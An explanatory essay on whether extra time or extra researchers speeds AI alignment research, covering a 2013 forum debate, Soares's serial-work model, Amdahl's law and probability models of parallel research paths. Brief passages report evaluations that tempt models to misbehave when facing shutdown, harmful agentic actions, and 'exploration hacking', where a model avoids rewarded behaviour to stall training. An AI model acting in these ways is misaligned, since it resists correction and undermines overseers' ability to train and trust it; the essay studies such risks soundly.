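# More Time or More Researchers: What Speeds Up AI Alignment Research

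## The question and how it arose

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, including systems that become more capable than the people overseeing them. Researchers develop theory, run experiments on what models learn in training, and look for ways to detect when a model has learned goals its developers did not intend. Many think their time is limited, because companies keep building more capable systems and a solution may come too late if someone builds a dangerous system first.

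Developers can notice that a failed capabilities experiment has produced a weak model and try again, but they may not get a second attempt after a serious alignment failure. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, a 2026 interview with the chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, draws this contrast. According to Reed, who wrote up the interview, Irving expects that full-blown superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of the standard method for training models on human feedback, expects much faster gains in 2027 and 2028, as 80,000 Hours reports in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. These are individual judgments,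 and superintelligence could arrive much later, but few people in the field plan as if they had unlimited time.

Would doubling the time left for alignment research achieve more than doubling the number of researchers? This matters to anyone choosing between training more researchers and campaigning to slow AI development. The answer depends on how much the combined output grows as more people work at once.

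### People, years and person-years

Headcount (N) is the number of people working on alignment at the same time. Available time (T) is the calendar time left before anyone needs the result. N people working for T years supply N × T person-years of work.

The question of whether to add time or researchers is worth asking only because person-years may not be interchangeable. In a hypothetical field of 100 people, 10 years of work supplies 1,000 person-years. Doubling either the headcount or the time gives 2,000, so if every person-year were equally useful, it would make no difference which was doubled.

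Stacking is the degree to which added researchers shorten the time to a result. With perfect stacking, doubling the number of researchers halves the time, so a problem that takes 100 people ten years takes 200 people five. Both groups need 1,000 person-years. If the 200 people need eight years instead, they use 1,600 person-years, and the extra 600 go to repeating one another's work, keeping one another informed, or waiting.

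Serial work consists of steps that must each wait for the one before, so extra people cannot shorten the sequence. An example is a proof that needs a lemma nobody has found yet. Parallel work consists of tasks that different people can do at the same time, such as checking forty models for the same fault. Most research contains both kinds of work. If the serial steps to a result take 15 years, 200 people with 10 years will fail, but 100 people with 20 years may succeed. If the work is entirely parallel, the two groups do equally well.

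### What "more time" can mean

People who say that alignment needs more time do not always mean the same thing by it.

People who call for more time usually mean a later deadline for everyone, with dangerous AI arriving in, for example, twenty years instead of ten. Governments or companies could delay it by halting AI development for a while or by slowing it throughout. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues for slowing. The choice affects research somewhat, because researchers would keep getting new systems to study during a slowdown but would have only existing ones during a pause.

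They can also mean more working hours per person. If 100 researchers spend half of each week on grant applications and errands, and someone else takes over those tasks, the deadline and the total of 1,000 person-years stay the same, but each researcher does twice as much research before the deadline. The same person does the extra work in sequence and remembers the earlier steps. This speeds up serial work when the bottleneck is somebody's thinking, but it doesn't shorten steps that take a fixed time, such as an experiment that has to run for a month.

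Or they mean faster work, where the same people work the same hours but finish each step sooner because they have better tools. Whether this amounts to more time depends on who else gets the tools. If AI developers speed up by the same proportion, the deadline arrives sooner, and alignment researchers finish only as many steps before it as they would have without the tools.

Much of the early argument about time and people ran these meanings together, because it began as an argument about economic growth.

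### The 2013 argument

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 12 June 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asked whether slower growth might be good news. Yudkowsky had helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and FAI was his abbreviation for "Friendly AI", a system whose goals stay good for humanity even as it improves itself. He pictured the future as a race between FAI and "unfriendly" AI, or UFAI.

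He thought the most likely reason for losing was the "total serial research depth" of a theory of stable self-improvement, and that a possible second was the problem of transferring human goals to a machine. He saw safety work as more mathematical and more dependent on insight, whereas the builders of an unfriendly system could cobble one together from many pieces. He therefore expected work on unfriendly AI to parallelize better, and probably also to gain more from raw computing power. A richer world puts more people and computers on everything at once, which helps the work that parallelizes. He would have preferred a default date for unfriendly AI of 2055 to one of 2035.

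Anticipating an objection, he granted that growth also pays for safety research, but he wrote that it pays for AI research in general too, and most of that works against safety. He did not propose slowing the economy, and thought attempts to do so would have very small effects and often be risky. Later in the thread he put the question more cleanly, asking whether the world would be better or worse placed to build a friendly AI if it had reached its 2013 level of development ten years sooner, in 2003.

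The argument requires safety work to parallelize worse than AI development does, not just badly. Otherwise, growth doesn't set safety work back relative to AI development. Whether more time helps more than more people is a simpler question, because it depends only on how safety work responds to each.

Wei Dai, another participant, reached a similar conclusion without relying on serial depth. In his example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world puts 10 units a year into the first and 1 into the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5 percent a year, it arrives after about 35. Either way, 100 units of safety work are done by then, a twentieth of what the problem requires, because the ratio between the two efforts stays at ten to one. Growth does, however, leave less calendar time for something to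 change that ratio. Yudkowsky added that the most likely source of such a change was the effective altruism movement and related movements, which were growing faster than the economy.

The commenter owencb, replying in Yudkowsky's thread, called this the strongest argument that growth might be bad, but he doubted the rest. He wrote that institutions such as peer review already make naturally serial work more parallel and have helped mathematicians explore new areas quickly. He also suspected Yudkowsky was imagining that the people then working on the problem would do a large share of all the work ever done on it. He argued that if the field was going to be much bigger later, its growth rate would matter more than anything else.

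That last remark complicates the earlier calculation with 100 people and 10 years, which assumes a constant headcount. If the 100 instead grew by an illustrative 20 percent a year, ten years would supply about 2,600 person-years and twenty years about 18,700, so doubling the time would multiply the total by about seven. Doubling the headcount at every date would still only double it. In a growing field, a later deadline brings more people as well as more years, and a fair comparison has to separate the benefits of each.

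### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky on 24 June 2013. She granted his other assumptions but argued that he had the effect of economic growth on parallelization backwards. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one person can do in sequence work that several people would once have done in parallel. The number of AI researchers at any moment need not rise, but each in effect works longer before a successor starts from ignorance. On this view, growth is like slowing time down, because improvements such as driverless cars and better coffee lids give everyone more hours for thinking.

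Grace was talking about more hours per person, and Yudkowsky about a later deadline. Both effects can be real at once, and which is larger depends on what a richer society does with its wealth. Grace supposed that the number of AI researchers would stay about the same. Yudkowsky was nearly certain that a wealthier planet would have more of them, and the decade since has supported him, with money drawing people and computers into AI on a very large scale. The effect Grace described is also limited, because freeing a researcher from chores might lengthen the working week by half but cannot make it ten times as long. Even so, ten years of continuous thinking by one person may be worth more than one year each from ten people.

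### Christiano's objection and Yudkowsky's odds

Christiano objected in the same thread that the argument combined too many uncertain claims. He listed five, thought none could defensibly be given a probability above one half, and put the chance that all five were true below 1 percent. He also thought that even if the argument were right, a little extra growth would do only slight harm. Multiplying that harm by its probability, he estimated that a 1 percent rise in productivity would make the future 0.00002 percent worse. He thought many ordinary benefits of growth, such as a lower risk of war, would far outweigh this.

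Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable, even one that has already happened, such as a moon landing, by splitting one route to it into a long list of conditions. He then went through the list and gave his own rough odds.

| Christiano's claim | Yudkowsky's odds in favour |
|---|---|
| The future depends above all on whether AI is friendly | 5:1 to 10:1 |
| This will happen quite soon, and relevant work has begun | none given; he thought it beside the point |
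| The outcome turns on having a theory of stable goals, and the theory is hard mainly because of its serial depth (two claims, which he merged) | 2:1 to 4:1 |
| A 1 percent economic boost this year noticeably affects how parallel the work is | 10:1 or better |

Yudkowsky did not multiply these probabilities, and he denied that the last was independent of the first. Multiplying them anyway gives between 50 and 65 percent, compared with Christiano's figure of less than 1 percent. Yudkowsky named the merged claim about serial depth as the main weak point. He defended it by arguing that the opposite claim, that friendly AI would parallelize better than unfriendly AI, had even less support.

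Christiano was not persuaded. He answered that there were many models of how AI might go well or badly, and that in most of them the worry about parallel work did not arise. In some, parallel work was an advantage. He also argued that if a million knowledge workers appeared one year and left the next, they would make the relevant work more parallel only if much of it was being done that year, which he doubted was true of 2013. The exchange left Yudkowsky less sure of his conclusion, though he did not give it up, and he noted the same of Wei Dai.

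Neither man had data on how research in any field responds when more people join it, so their odds are best read as intuitions. Most of Christiano's scepticism was also aimed at claims that don't bear on the trade-off between researchers and time. Accepting or rejecting the whole theory about economic growth doesn't settle whether alignment research contains long sequences of steps that must be done in order.

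### A uniform speed-up

Christiano returned to the subject six years later, in episode 62 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, published on 5 August 2019. *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) gives the full transcript. While they were discussing an earlier interview with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, Robert Wiblin asked whether people should be pleased if all AI progress, in both safety and capabilities, went 20 percent faster. That discussion starts at 1:10:38, according to Bensinger's *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*. Christiano said the speedup "doesn't matter that much from an alignment perspective". He thought everything would happen sooner, with second-order effects from things like how much computing hardware existed at the time. He found the direction of those effects very hard to judge.

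Christiano's answer does not refute the idea that safety research parallelizes badly, though readers have since cited it as a rejection of that idea. Wiblin stipulated in his question that safety work speeds up by the same 20 percent as everything else, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. If new money and new people speed up AI development but not a chain of insights, the speed-up isn't uniform and Christiano's answer does not apply.

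A few minutes later he addressed the question more directly. He imagined a world with twice as many people in machine learning, half of whom cared a great deal about the long-term outcome, and thought it would be better overall. The main drawback he saw was less time to think about alignment. So in 2019 he was willing to give up some years in exchange for more people. He hoped this would make the field more likely to handle problems well when they came, but he didn't estimate how much research the newcomers would do.

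By 2026 he had moved towards wanting more time. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his Hinton Lectures, he argued that AI developers should probably slow down now, until the world has the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. This argument would hold even if alignment research could be divided perfectly among more researchers. Nate Soares of MIRI made a separate case for more time in a short 2022 note, based on research steps that nobody can speed up.

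## The argument that some steps cannot be hurried

Soares wrote his 2022 note in answer to researchers whose work makes AI systems more capable as well as safer. They would tell him that their research advanced alignment more than it advanced capabilities, and so did more good than harm. Soares thought this was the wrong comparison, because capabilities progress brings dangerous AI closer. If part of alignment takes a fixed number of years however many people work on it, the lost years may be worth more than the research gained.

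### A toy model with a 25-year minimum

He illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work people do, takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought it more realistic that 1,800 people would need ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them faster.

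Four people can work on the long pieces side by side, so the earliest possible finish is year 25. Another 36 people, each completing five short pieces in turn, would finish all 180 in the same 25 years, so 40 people are enough to meet that date. Twenty people would take 50 years, so going from 20 to 40 halves the time, which is perfect stacking. Increasing the number from 40 to 80, or even to 80,000, would not make the project finish any sooner.

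Now suppose only 20 years are available. Forty people supply 800 person-years and don't finish. Eighty people supply 1,600, far more than the problem requires, but they don't finish either, because each long piece takes 25 years. Forty people with 40 years also supply 1,600 person-years, and they finish in year 25.

In Soares's example, AGI is 26 years away and the long pieces of work take 25 years, so they can finish a year early. If someone's research brings AGI forward by two years, they finish a year too late. He called such a loss of time "a death sentence", even if the research completed all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

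The example is stark because Soares put AGI 26 years away. Had it been 40 years away, losing two years would not have mattered, and had it been 20, the project would have failed anyway. Since nobody knows the date, it makes more sense to ask how much the loss lowers the chance of finishing in time. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. A field that needs 25 years then has a 62.5 percent chance of finishing first. Moving the whole range two years earlier cuts that to 57.5 percent, and doubling a field of 40 people would not recover any of the loss. But a field of 20 people, which needs 50 years, has no chance under the original range, and doubling it raises the chance to 62.5 percent. So even in Soares's model, extra people help more than extra time until the field is large enough to finish its parallel work while the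 serial work runs. At the low efficiency he thought realistic, that takes several hundred people, not 40.

The minimum time also depends on which pieces must wait for others. Soares's example works only if people can do the short pieces before the long ones are finished. If the short pieces need the results of the long ones, nobody can start them until year 25, and the earliest finish is year 30. If the four long pieces had to follow one another, the earliest finish would be year 100. Soares said his real picture of the research was more complex, and the figures are not a forecast.

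### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers met the same limit decades earlier. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was defending single fast processors against proposals to link many processors together. About 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary production runs, he reported, went on housekeeping for the data, and this work seemed to be sequential. A specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. If a fifth of the work remains sequential, even unlimited processors can make the whole job only five times faster, and Amdahl put the ceiling at five to seven times. His paper contains no equations, but the usual formula for what people now call Amdahl's law is short:

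time = serial part + parallel part / N

N is the number of processors or researchers, and the two parts add up to the time one of them would need alone. The table gives the time saved by doubling N from three starting points. Perfect stacking would save 50 percent in every case.

| Serial share of the work | From 1 to 2 people | From 10 to 20 | From 100 to 200 | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
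| 10% | 45% | 24% | 4% | 10 times |
| 50% | 25% | 5% | 0.5% | 2 times |
| 90% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.06% | 1.1 times |

In a large group, even a small share of serial work can take up most of the calendar time. When a tenth of the work is serial and 100 people share the rest, the serial tenth takes up about 92 percent of the time. How much alignment would gain from twice as many researchers therefore depends on how much of the current schedule serial steps take up. If they take up 10 percent, doubling the headcount shortens the schedule by 45 percent. The reduction falls to 25 percent if they take up 50 percent, and to 5 percent if they take up 90 percent.

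The formula is optimistic in leaving out the time spent on coordination. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one but deliver only 1.8 times the performance, because they would sometimes interfere with each other. Some programs even run more slowly past a certain number of processors, because the processors spend more and more of their time communicating. Researchers also spend time communicating, through meetings and papers.

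In another respect, Amdahl's law is pessimistic, because it takes the size of the job as fixed. Justin Rattner of Intel wrote in a comment printed with a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper that on larger problems the sequential share can shrink until it hardly matters, and very large numbers of processors then work efficiently. Alignment researchers can also take on larger jobs. In the time that 100 people need to test 100 models for hidden goals, 200 people can test 200. They would miss fewer faults, but if the tests depend on a theory of what a hidden goal is, they would not have that theory any sooner.

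Amdahl's law applies to AI developers too. If building AGI also involves a long serial chain, an extra engineer at an AI company who does only parallel tasks barely changes when AGI arrives, and Soares's complaint against that engineer is much weaker. Yudkowsky's 2013 argument depended on comparing how serial alignment research and AGI development are, but Soares's toy model represents AGI development only by an arrival date.

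### Which alignment work is serial

Soares's rule of thumb was that the closer research is to observing how existing systems behave, the more people can do it at once. His clearest example of parallel work was what he called "AI psychologizing". If developers had built a fairly comprehensible mind and had good tools for looking inside it, many people could study it and work out how it thinks. He doubted that the field would get that far, but if it did, he could imagine most of the person-years in alignment going to this work.

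He thought work that depends on having the right concepts is more serial, including the theory of minds and of optimization. People might need a lot of this work before they could reliably direct a powerful system to a task of their choosing. Much current research falls somewhere in between and is hard to place. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, hundreds of people can each examine a different part of a model. But somebody first has to find a good way of describing the parts, and a better description can make the earlier examinations obsolete.

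Soares offered two reasons why conceptual work takes so long. The first is that a single person may have to rethink a subject from the ground up. He doubted that anyone could produce something like Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, unless some researcher could "retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years". The second is that a field often grows up around subtly wrong concepts, which a new generation then has to replace. These newcomers have learned the flawed version well enough to see the problem and are young enough to look at it differently. He saw this pattern in the history of analysis, meta-mathematics and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, he argued, five years will not be enough however important the field has become by then, and even 25 years struck him as fast.

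Soares made this argument in reply to an imaginary colleague who expects that once a misaligned mind exists, the best scientists will turn to alignment and supply a huge number of researcher-years in a short time. Soares doubted that they would, but said that it would not save the situation even if they did, because he expected at most a handful of calendar years after the first rudimentary AGI.

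The two explanations differ on how new researchers would help. If progress depends on one person thinking a problem through, newcomers can help mainly by freeing that person's time. But if it depends on a new generation with a fresh view, the newcomers will make the advance themselves, and a field that recruits nobody will not get the new concepts it needs, no matter how much time passes.

### Testing the historical examples

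Soares picked general relativity and Grothendieck's geometry because they took long, concentrated effort, so they can show that such advances exist but not how common they are, or whether more people would have brought them sooner. Neither man worked alone. Einstein began working on gravity in 1907 and had his final equations in November 1915, with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, who introduced him to the geometry of curved spaces that he needed. Grothendieck wrote his main treatise with Jean Dieudonné and ran a seminar in which colleagues and students worked out much of the theory. Einstein's eight years are also much less than 25, though Soares meant the 25 years to cover several rounds of new concepts.

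A reader of the note objected that all these examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be among the most serial things people do. Engineering is much easier to divide among people, and the reader cited how fast technology advances in wartime, when governments put large numbers of people on a problem. The familiar case is the American atomic bomb project, which took about three years from 1942. But chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in 1938, so the engineers already knew the central physical fact when they started. Wartime speed is therefore evidence about how fast work goes after that kind of discovery.

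The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* lists inventions that had to wait for advances outside their own field. Many machines needed gears, chains and bearings that required precision machining. Builders could not put up skyscrapers until they had cheap steel girders, so a larger team of architects in 1800 would not have helped. Alignment researchers might similarly have to wait for a model capable enough to show the behaviour they want to study.

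### Whether alignment is an engineering problem yet

People who agreed with Soares responded to the wartime comparison by saying that alignment was not yet ready for engineers to take over. They argued that people did not yet know what a solution would involve, even in principle. Once somebody had invented a framework, a very large number of engineers could work on it in parallel, improving it in small steps against agreed measures.

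MIRI, the institute where Soares worked, published an earlier version of this view in 2013. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* takes causation as its example. Philosophers disputed for centuries whether anyone could learn what causes what, and slowly clarified ideas such as probability and the counterfactual. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others developed mathematics for inferring causes from data, which programmers could then implement in software. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* argues that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering and much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. By 2013 researchers had expressed toy versions of two parts of the problem of stable self-modification in mathematics, but they did not claim to have solved even those parts philosophically. The account is plausible, but the one case of causal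 inference is weak evidence of how long the philosophical stage generally lasts, or of whether more philosophers would have shortened it.

Still, much alignment work now looks like engineering. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes how Anthropic measures the alignment of its Claude models. One AI system tries to draw a model into misbehaving in a set scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and another scores the transcript. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best available. The models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 scored much better than those released in May. Simple remedies worked well against harmful actions by models acting as agents. Anthropic added some training examples and other training material aimed at these actions, and their measured rate fell to about zero from September's model onwards. One person did most of that work. Problems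 like this, with a score, a known fault and a remedy that one person can build, are close to the kind that a larger staff can divide up.

Leike does not extend this to systems more capable than people. Today's methods rely on researchers being able to read and understand a model's output, and once they can't, he expects many of the methods to stop working in the same way. His team spent much of 2025 on methods of overseeing hard tasks that have no clear right answer, but it made little progress and does not really know why. A team missing a concept it needed would have roughly this experience, though one team's disappointing year could have other causes. Leike guesses that the team's practice tasks were a kind that benefits little from extra reasoning.

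Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement does not keep up with the rising stakes. People disagree about whether success on today's systems is evidence about the hard part at all. A commenter on the 2025 post *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that it is, because the systems developers built resemble a multitude of humans more than the ruthless optimizers that pessimists predicted before 2020. If that resemblance lasts as capabilities grow, the field may need much less new theory than Soares supposed, but results from models that people can still supervise can't establish that the resemblance will last.

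Researchers may not need a complete theory first. They might develop practical methods that are good enough for the next generation of systems, use those systems to help align the generation after, and stay just ahead. The serial chain would then consist of many short steps, each of which has to be finished before the next model arrives. OpenAI's 2023 plan was of this type. Leike, then at OpenAI, discussed it in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023). A new team would build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Work that takes people 25 years fits that schedule only if machines can do it faster. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, so the plan's outcome is not much evidence either way.

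Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks the risk from misalignment is "very elastic to how much people try". He has written that the existential risk could fall to 7 percent given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. His estimate seems to favor adding researchers, but it does not separate the effect of more effort from that of more time, because coordination between governments could also delay dangerous AI.

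### Dividing theoretical work among people

The UK's AI Security Institute has made the most developed attempt to divide alignment theory into problems that researchers can work on in parallel. In a 2025 account of its research agenda, the institute's alignment team proposes to start by sketching a safety case (a structured argument that a particular system is safe) and leaving the unproved parts open. Each gap becomes a research problem, stated where possible in the terms of an existing field such as complexity theory, so that specialists can work on it without first learning all of alignment.

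*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) works through an example based on debate, a method of training AI systems to give honest answers by having them argue against each other. The main claim is that the model is safe to use on some range of problems. The claims supporting it include a mathematical one, that the debaters are honest at every equilibrium of the game, and an empirical one, that training has brought the model to such an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, no debater could do better by changing strategy. A model could prevent training from reaching one by avoiding behaviour that would be rewarded, which researchers call exploration hacking. Some people can look for this by searching for inputs on which an apparently well-behaved model would misbehave, while others design debate rules on the assumption that the search will succeed.

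UK AISI's team thinks most of these questions can be studied independently of one another, and that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists. If so, Soares overestimated how much of the theory has to be done in sequence. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, now pays for research in these areas.

The team itself acknowledges that many of the problems on its list are not yet concrete enough to work on, and that it is far from being able to make the kind of safety case it wants. Existing theory also predicts that debate will fail in some games, because a dishonest debater can produce an argument so tangled that exposing its flaw is harder than producing the argument. A new protocol may fix this. If it can't, some of the work done on the assumption that the protocol is sound will have to wait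 for another one.

People can solve the parts of a safety case separately, but the case needs all of them. If it has ten parts, each with an independent 80 percent chance of success, all ten will succeed only about 11 percent of the time. Otherwise somebody has to redesign the argument around the failure, which adds a serial step. Choosing the parts well takes the kind of insight that Soares had in mind. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* comes close to granting this when it compares the subject today to information theory before the concept of entropy, and suggests that a few ideas, once formalised, could suddenly make intractable problems approachable. More theorists may raise the chance that one of them finds such an idea, but those whose problems depend on it still have to wait.

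A field can also speed up the people the serial steps depend on. Grace proposed freeing their hours, and a specialist on call can explain in an afternoon mathematics that would otherwise take them a week to find and learn. Amdahl made the same point about computers, arguing that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up at nearly the same rate. More help does nothing for a researcher who has started from the wrong idea, but a field can guard against that by having other researchers start from different ideas at the same time.

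## What is gained by trying several paths at once

Researchers who start from different ideas follow parallel paths, which are separate attempts at the same goal where only one needs to succeed. Adding people to start new paths helps even if no path goes any faster, because the field finishes when its quickest path does. How much they help depends on how widely completion times vary between paths.

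Suppose researchers each work on a different path, with no contact between them, and each path takes 20 years on average. If every path takes exactly 20 years, a hundred researchers finish no sooner than one. If the times follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3 years, about two-thirds of the paths take between 17 and 23 years, and the first of two finishes after 18.3 years on average. If the times are exponential, meaning that an unfinished path has the same chance of succeeding each year however long it has been running, the first of N paths finishes after 20/N years on average.

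| Number of paths | All take exactly 20 years | Normal, standard deviation 3 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 20 | 18.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 15.4 | 2 |
| 100 | 20 | 12.5 | 0.2 |

If the time a path takes to succeed is normally distributed, having a hundred times as many people saves 7.5 years. If it is exponentially distributed, the time needed falls in proportion to the number of people, and a hundred people need about ten weeks. That is implausible for a hard research problem, but it follows from assuming that a path can succeed in its first week.

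### Doubling the time or doubling the headcount

The Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, covers many such cases with one formula. The chance that a single path has succeeded by time T is 1 − exp(−(T/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k the shape. All N independent paths fail together with probability exp(−(T/s)^k) multiplied by itself N times, so

chance of at least one success by time T = 1 − exp(−N(T/s)^k)

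Doubling N doubles N(T/s)^k, and doubling T multiplies it by 2^k. Doubling the time therefore helps more than doubling the number of people when k is above 1, less when k is below 1, and equally when k is 1. This holds for any number of paths and any deadline.

The value of k determines whether a path becomes more likely to succeed the longer someone has pursued it. When k is above 1, work accumulates, so the tenth year is more likely to bring the result than the first. When k is 1, earlier work doesn't change the chance of success. When k is below 1, a path that hasn't worked early probably won't work soon, so starting a new one is worth more than spending another year on it.

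Suppose a field has a 20 percent chance of succeeding before its deadline. Doubling the number of paths raises that chance to 36 percent for any value of k. The table shows the chance if the field doubles its time instead.

| k | Chance after doubling the time | Increase in headcount with the same effect | Average time saved by doubling the headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 1.4 times | 75% |
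| 1 | 36% | 2 times | 50% |
| 2 | 59% | 4 times | 29% |
| 3 | 83% | 8 times | 21% |
| 4 | 97% | 16 times | 16% |

A Weibull distribution with the same mean and spread as the normal example has a k of about 8. At that value, it would take roughly 250 times as many people to match the effect of doubling the time.

Serial steps are one source of a high k. Suppose a path has four steps in a row, each taking an exponentially distributed time with a mean of five years, and researchers don't share results. One researcher has a 2 percent chance of finishing in five years and a 14 percent chance in ten. The field would need eight researchers to reach 14 percent in five years. The advantage of extra time over extra researchers shrinks as the deadline gets longer relative to the work ahead. Going from 20 years to 40, for example, is worth slightly less than having four times as many researchers.

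The formula also assumes that every path starts today, but alignment researchers have been working for years, and a newcomer with a new idea starts from the beginning. If k is 2 and existing paths are ten years old with ten years remaining, then adding an equal number of new paths multiplies the exponent by 1.3, while doubling the remaining time multiplies it by 2.7. If k is 1, new paths are at no disadvantage, because earlier years of work give no head start.

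### What mathematical conjectures suggest about k

Nobody has measured k for alignment research. Mathematics offers a rough comparison, since people record when conjectures are stated and settled. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected dates for 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, 60 settled and 84 open. They could not reject the simplest model, k = 1, in which an open conjecture has a 1 percent chance of being settled each year regardless of its age. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) found that an exponential curve fits closely, with a half-life of 117 years. This implies an average wait of about 170 years, compared with Hisano and Sornette's 100.

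The data are too thin to settle the matter. Hisano and Sornette tried four families of curve and found that none fit significantly better than the others. Conjectures proved within a few years seldom become famous enough to list. The number of mathematicians also grew, which would mean conjectures were resolved faster in later years and raise the apparent k. But the number of new conjectures grew by about 2 percent a year, close to the growth rate of world population, which Hisano and Sornette used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, so the number of people per conjecture may not have changed much.

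Pooling many problems can also make k look lower than it is for each problem. Easy conjectures are solved first, so those still open after fifty years are mostly hard. Even if work on each conjecture accumulates, the group can be solved at a constant rate. A funder considering one problem of unknown difficulty needs the k for that problem, which is probably higher than the k for the group.

These figures describe human mathematicians. They are no guide to how long today's conjectures will stay open, because AI models began solving old open problems in quick succession in 2026. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős.

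### A minimum duration

If every path takes at least five years, and the other 15 years of the 20-year average are an exponentially distributed wait, then the first of N independent paths finishes after 5 + 15/N years on average. That is 12.5 years for two paths, 6.5 for ten and just over 5 for a hundred, so adding people can't make the work more than four times as fast.

Setting a minimum time before any path can succeed always strengthens the case for more time over more researchers. If the minimum is five years, a ten-year deadline leaves only five years in which a path can succeed. Moving the deadline to 20 years leaves 15, which helps as much as tripling the headcount. With a six-year deadline, doubling the time helps as much as having seven times as many people. Soares's 25-year pieces of work are the extreme case, in which the minimum is the whole duration.

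Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, tested this reasoning on computer programs that search for the answer to a puzzle from a random starting point. They ran up to 256 copies at once and stopped when the first copy found an answer. Measured in search steps, 256 copies were 48 times as fast as one at arranging a series of musical notes, 45 times as fast at filling a magic square, and 290 times as fast at finding a grid pattern used in sonar. The last figure probably exceeds 256 by chance, since each figure is an average of 50 runs.

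The difference came from how the lengths of single runs varied. On the musical puzzle, the shortest of 720 runs took about 1 percent of the average number of steps. Even that small minimum meant that the fitted curve implied a maximum speedup of 91 times, however many copies ran. The shortest run on the sonar puzzle took about 0.2 percent of the average, close enough to zero that Truchet and colleagues treated the times as purely exponential. Their formula overestimated the speedup on the musical puzzle, predicting 67 times instead of 48.

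On the magic square, 16 copies were slightly more than 16 times as fast as one. A few single runs took very long and raised the average, as happens when k is below 1, and with many copies there is no need to wait for those runs to finish. Research probably has such paths too, on which someone spends a decade because of an unlucky start. But no researcher can learn a field and test an idea in 1 percent of the average time, so this minimum time will limit the speedup from adding researchers at far fewer than 256.

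### Dead ends

Real ideas can be wrong, though the discussion so far has assumed that every path succeeds if someone follows it for long enough. If one path in ten is sound, a lone researcher who never changes course has at most a 10 percent chance of success, however much time they have. Ten researchers on independent paths have a 65 percent chance that at least one path is sound, and twenty have an 88 percent chance.

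The possibility of dead ends strengthens the case for adding researchers, but only if the deadline is long enough for a sound path to finish. The next table includes dead ends and uses the earlier normal distribution for sound paths, which take 20 years on average with a standard deviation of 3 years.

| Deadline | 10 paths | 20 paths, same deadline | 10 paths, twice the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 5% | 9% | 65% |
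| 20 years | 40% | 64% | 65% |
| 25 years | 63% | 86% | 65% |

With 15 years available, extra time is far better than extra researchers. With 25, extra time adds almost nothing, because nearly all the paths that can succeed have already done so, and the rest are dead ends. At 20 years the two are about equal, even though completion times vary so little that extra time would be clearly better if there were no dead ends. Someone who expects alignment to take much longer than the time left should still prefer extra time, however many of the current ideas are wrong.

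Adding people has less of an advantage over adding time if researchers can recognise a dead end and leave it. Suppose each attempt takes five years and then either works or visibly fails. Ten people make 20 attempts in ten years, and so do twenty people in five. If the attempts are independent, both groups have the same chance of success. The larger group has a clear advantage only when people stay on hopeless paths, perhaps because failure looks like slow progress or because their careers depend on the idea.

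### Mistakes that paths have in common

The most generous assumption in these calculations is that researchers' attempts succeed or fail independently. In practice, researchers read the same papers, learn from the same supervisors and test their ideas on the same models. Suppose that 100 researchers follow only five ideas, that each idea has an independent 20 percent chance of being right, and that everyone who follows an idea succeeds or fails with it. The chance that at least one idea succeeds is then 67 percent. Adding a hundred people to the same five ideas might bring the result sooner but wouldn't change that chance, while adding one person with a sixth idea would raise it to 74 percent.

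All current approaches may also share a mistake. If there is a 30 percent chance that they all depend on a false assumption, adding people who accept it can't raise the chance of success above 70 percent. More time helps only if somebody uses it to find the mistake. Soares expected finding it to take a new generation, but newcomers from another discipline might find it sooner if they don't pick up the assumption while learning the field.

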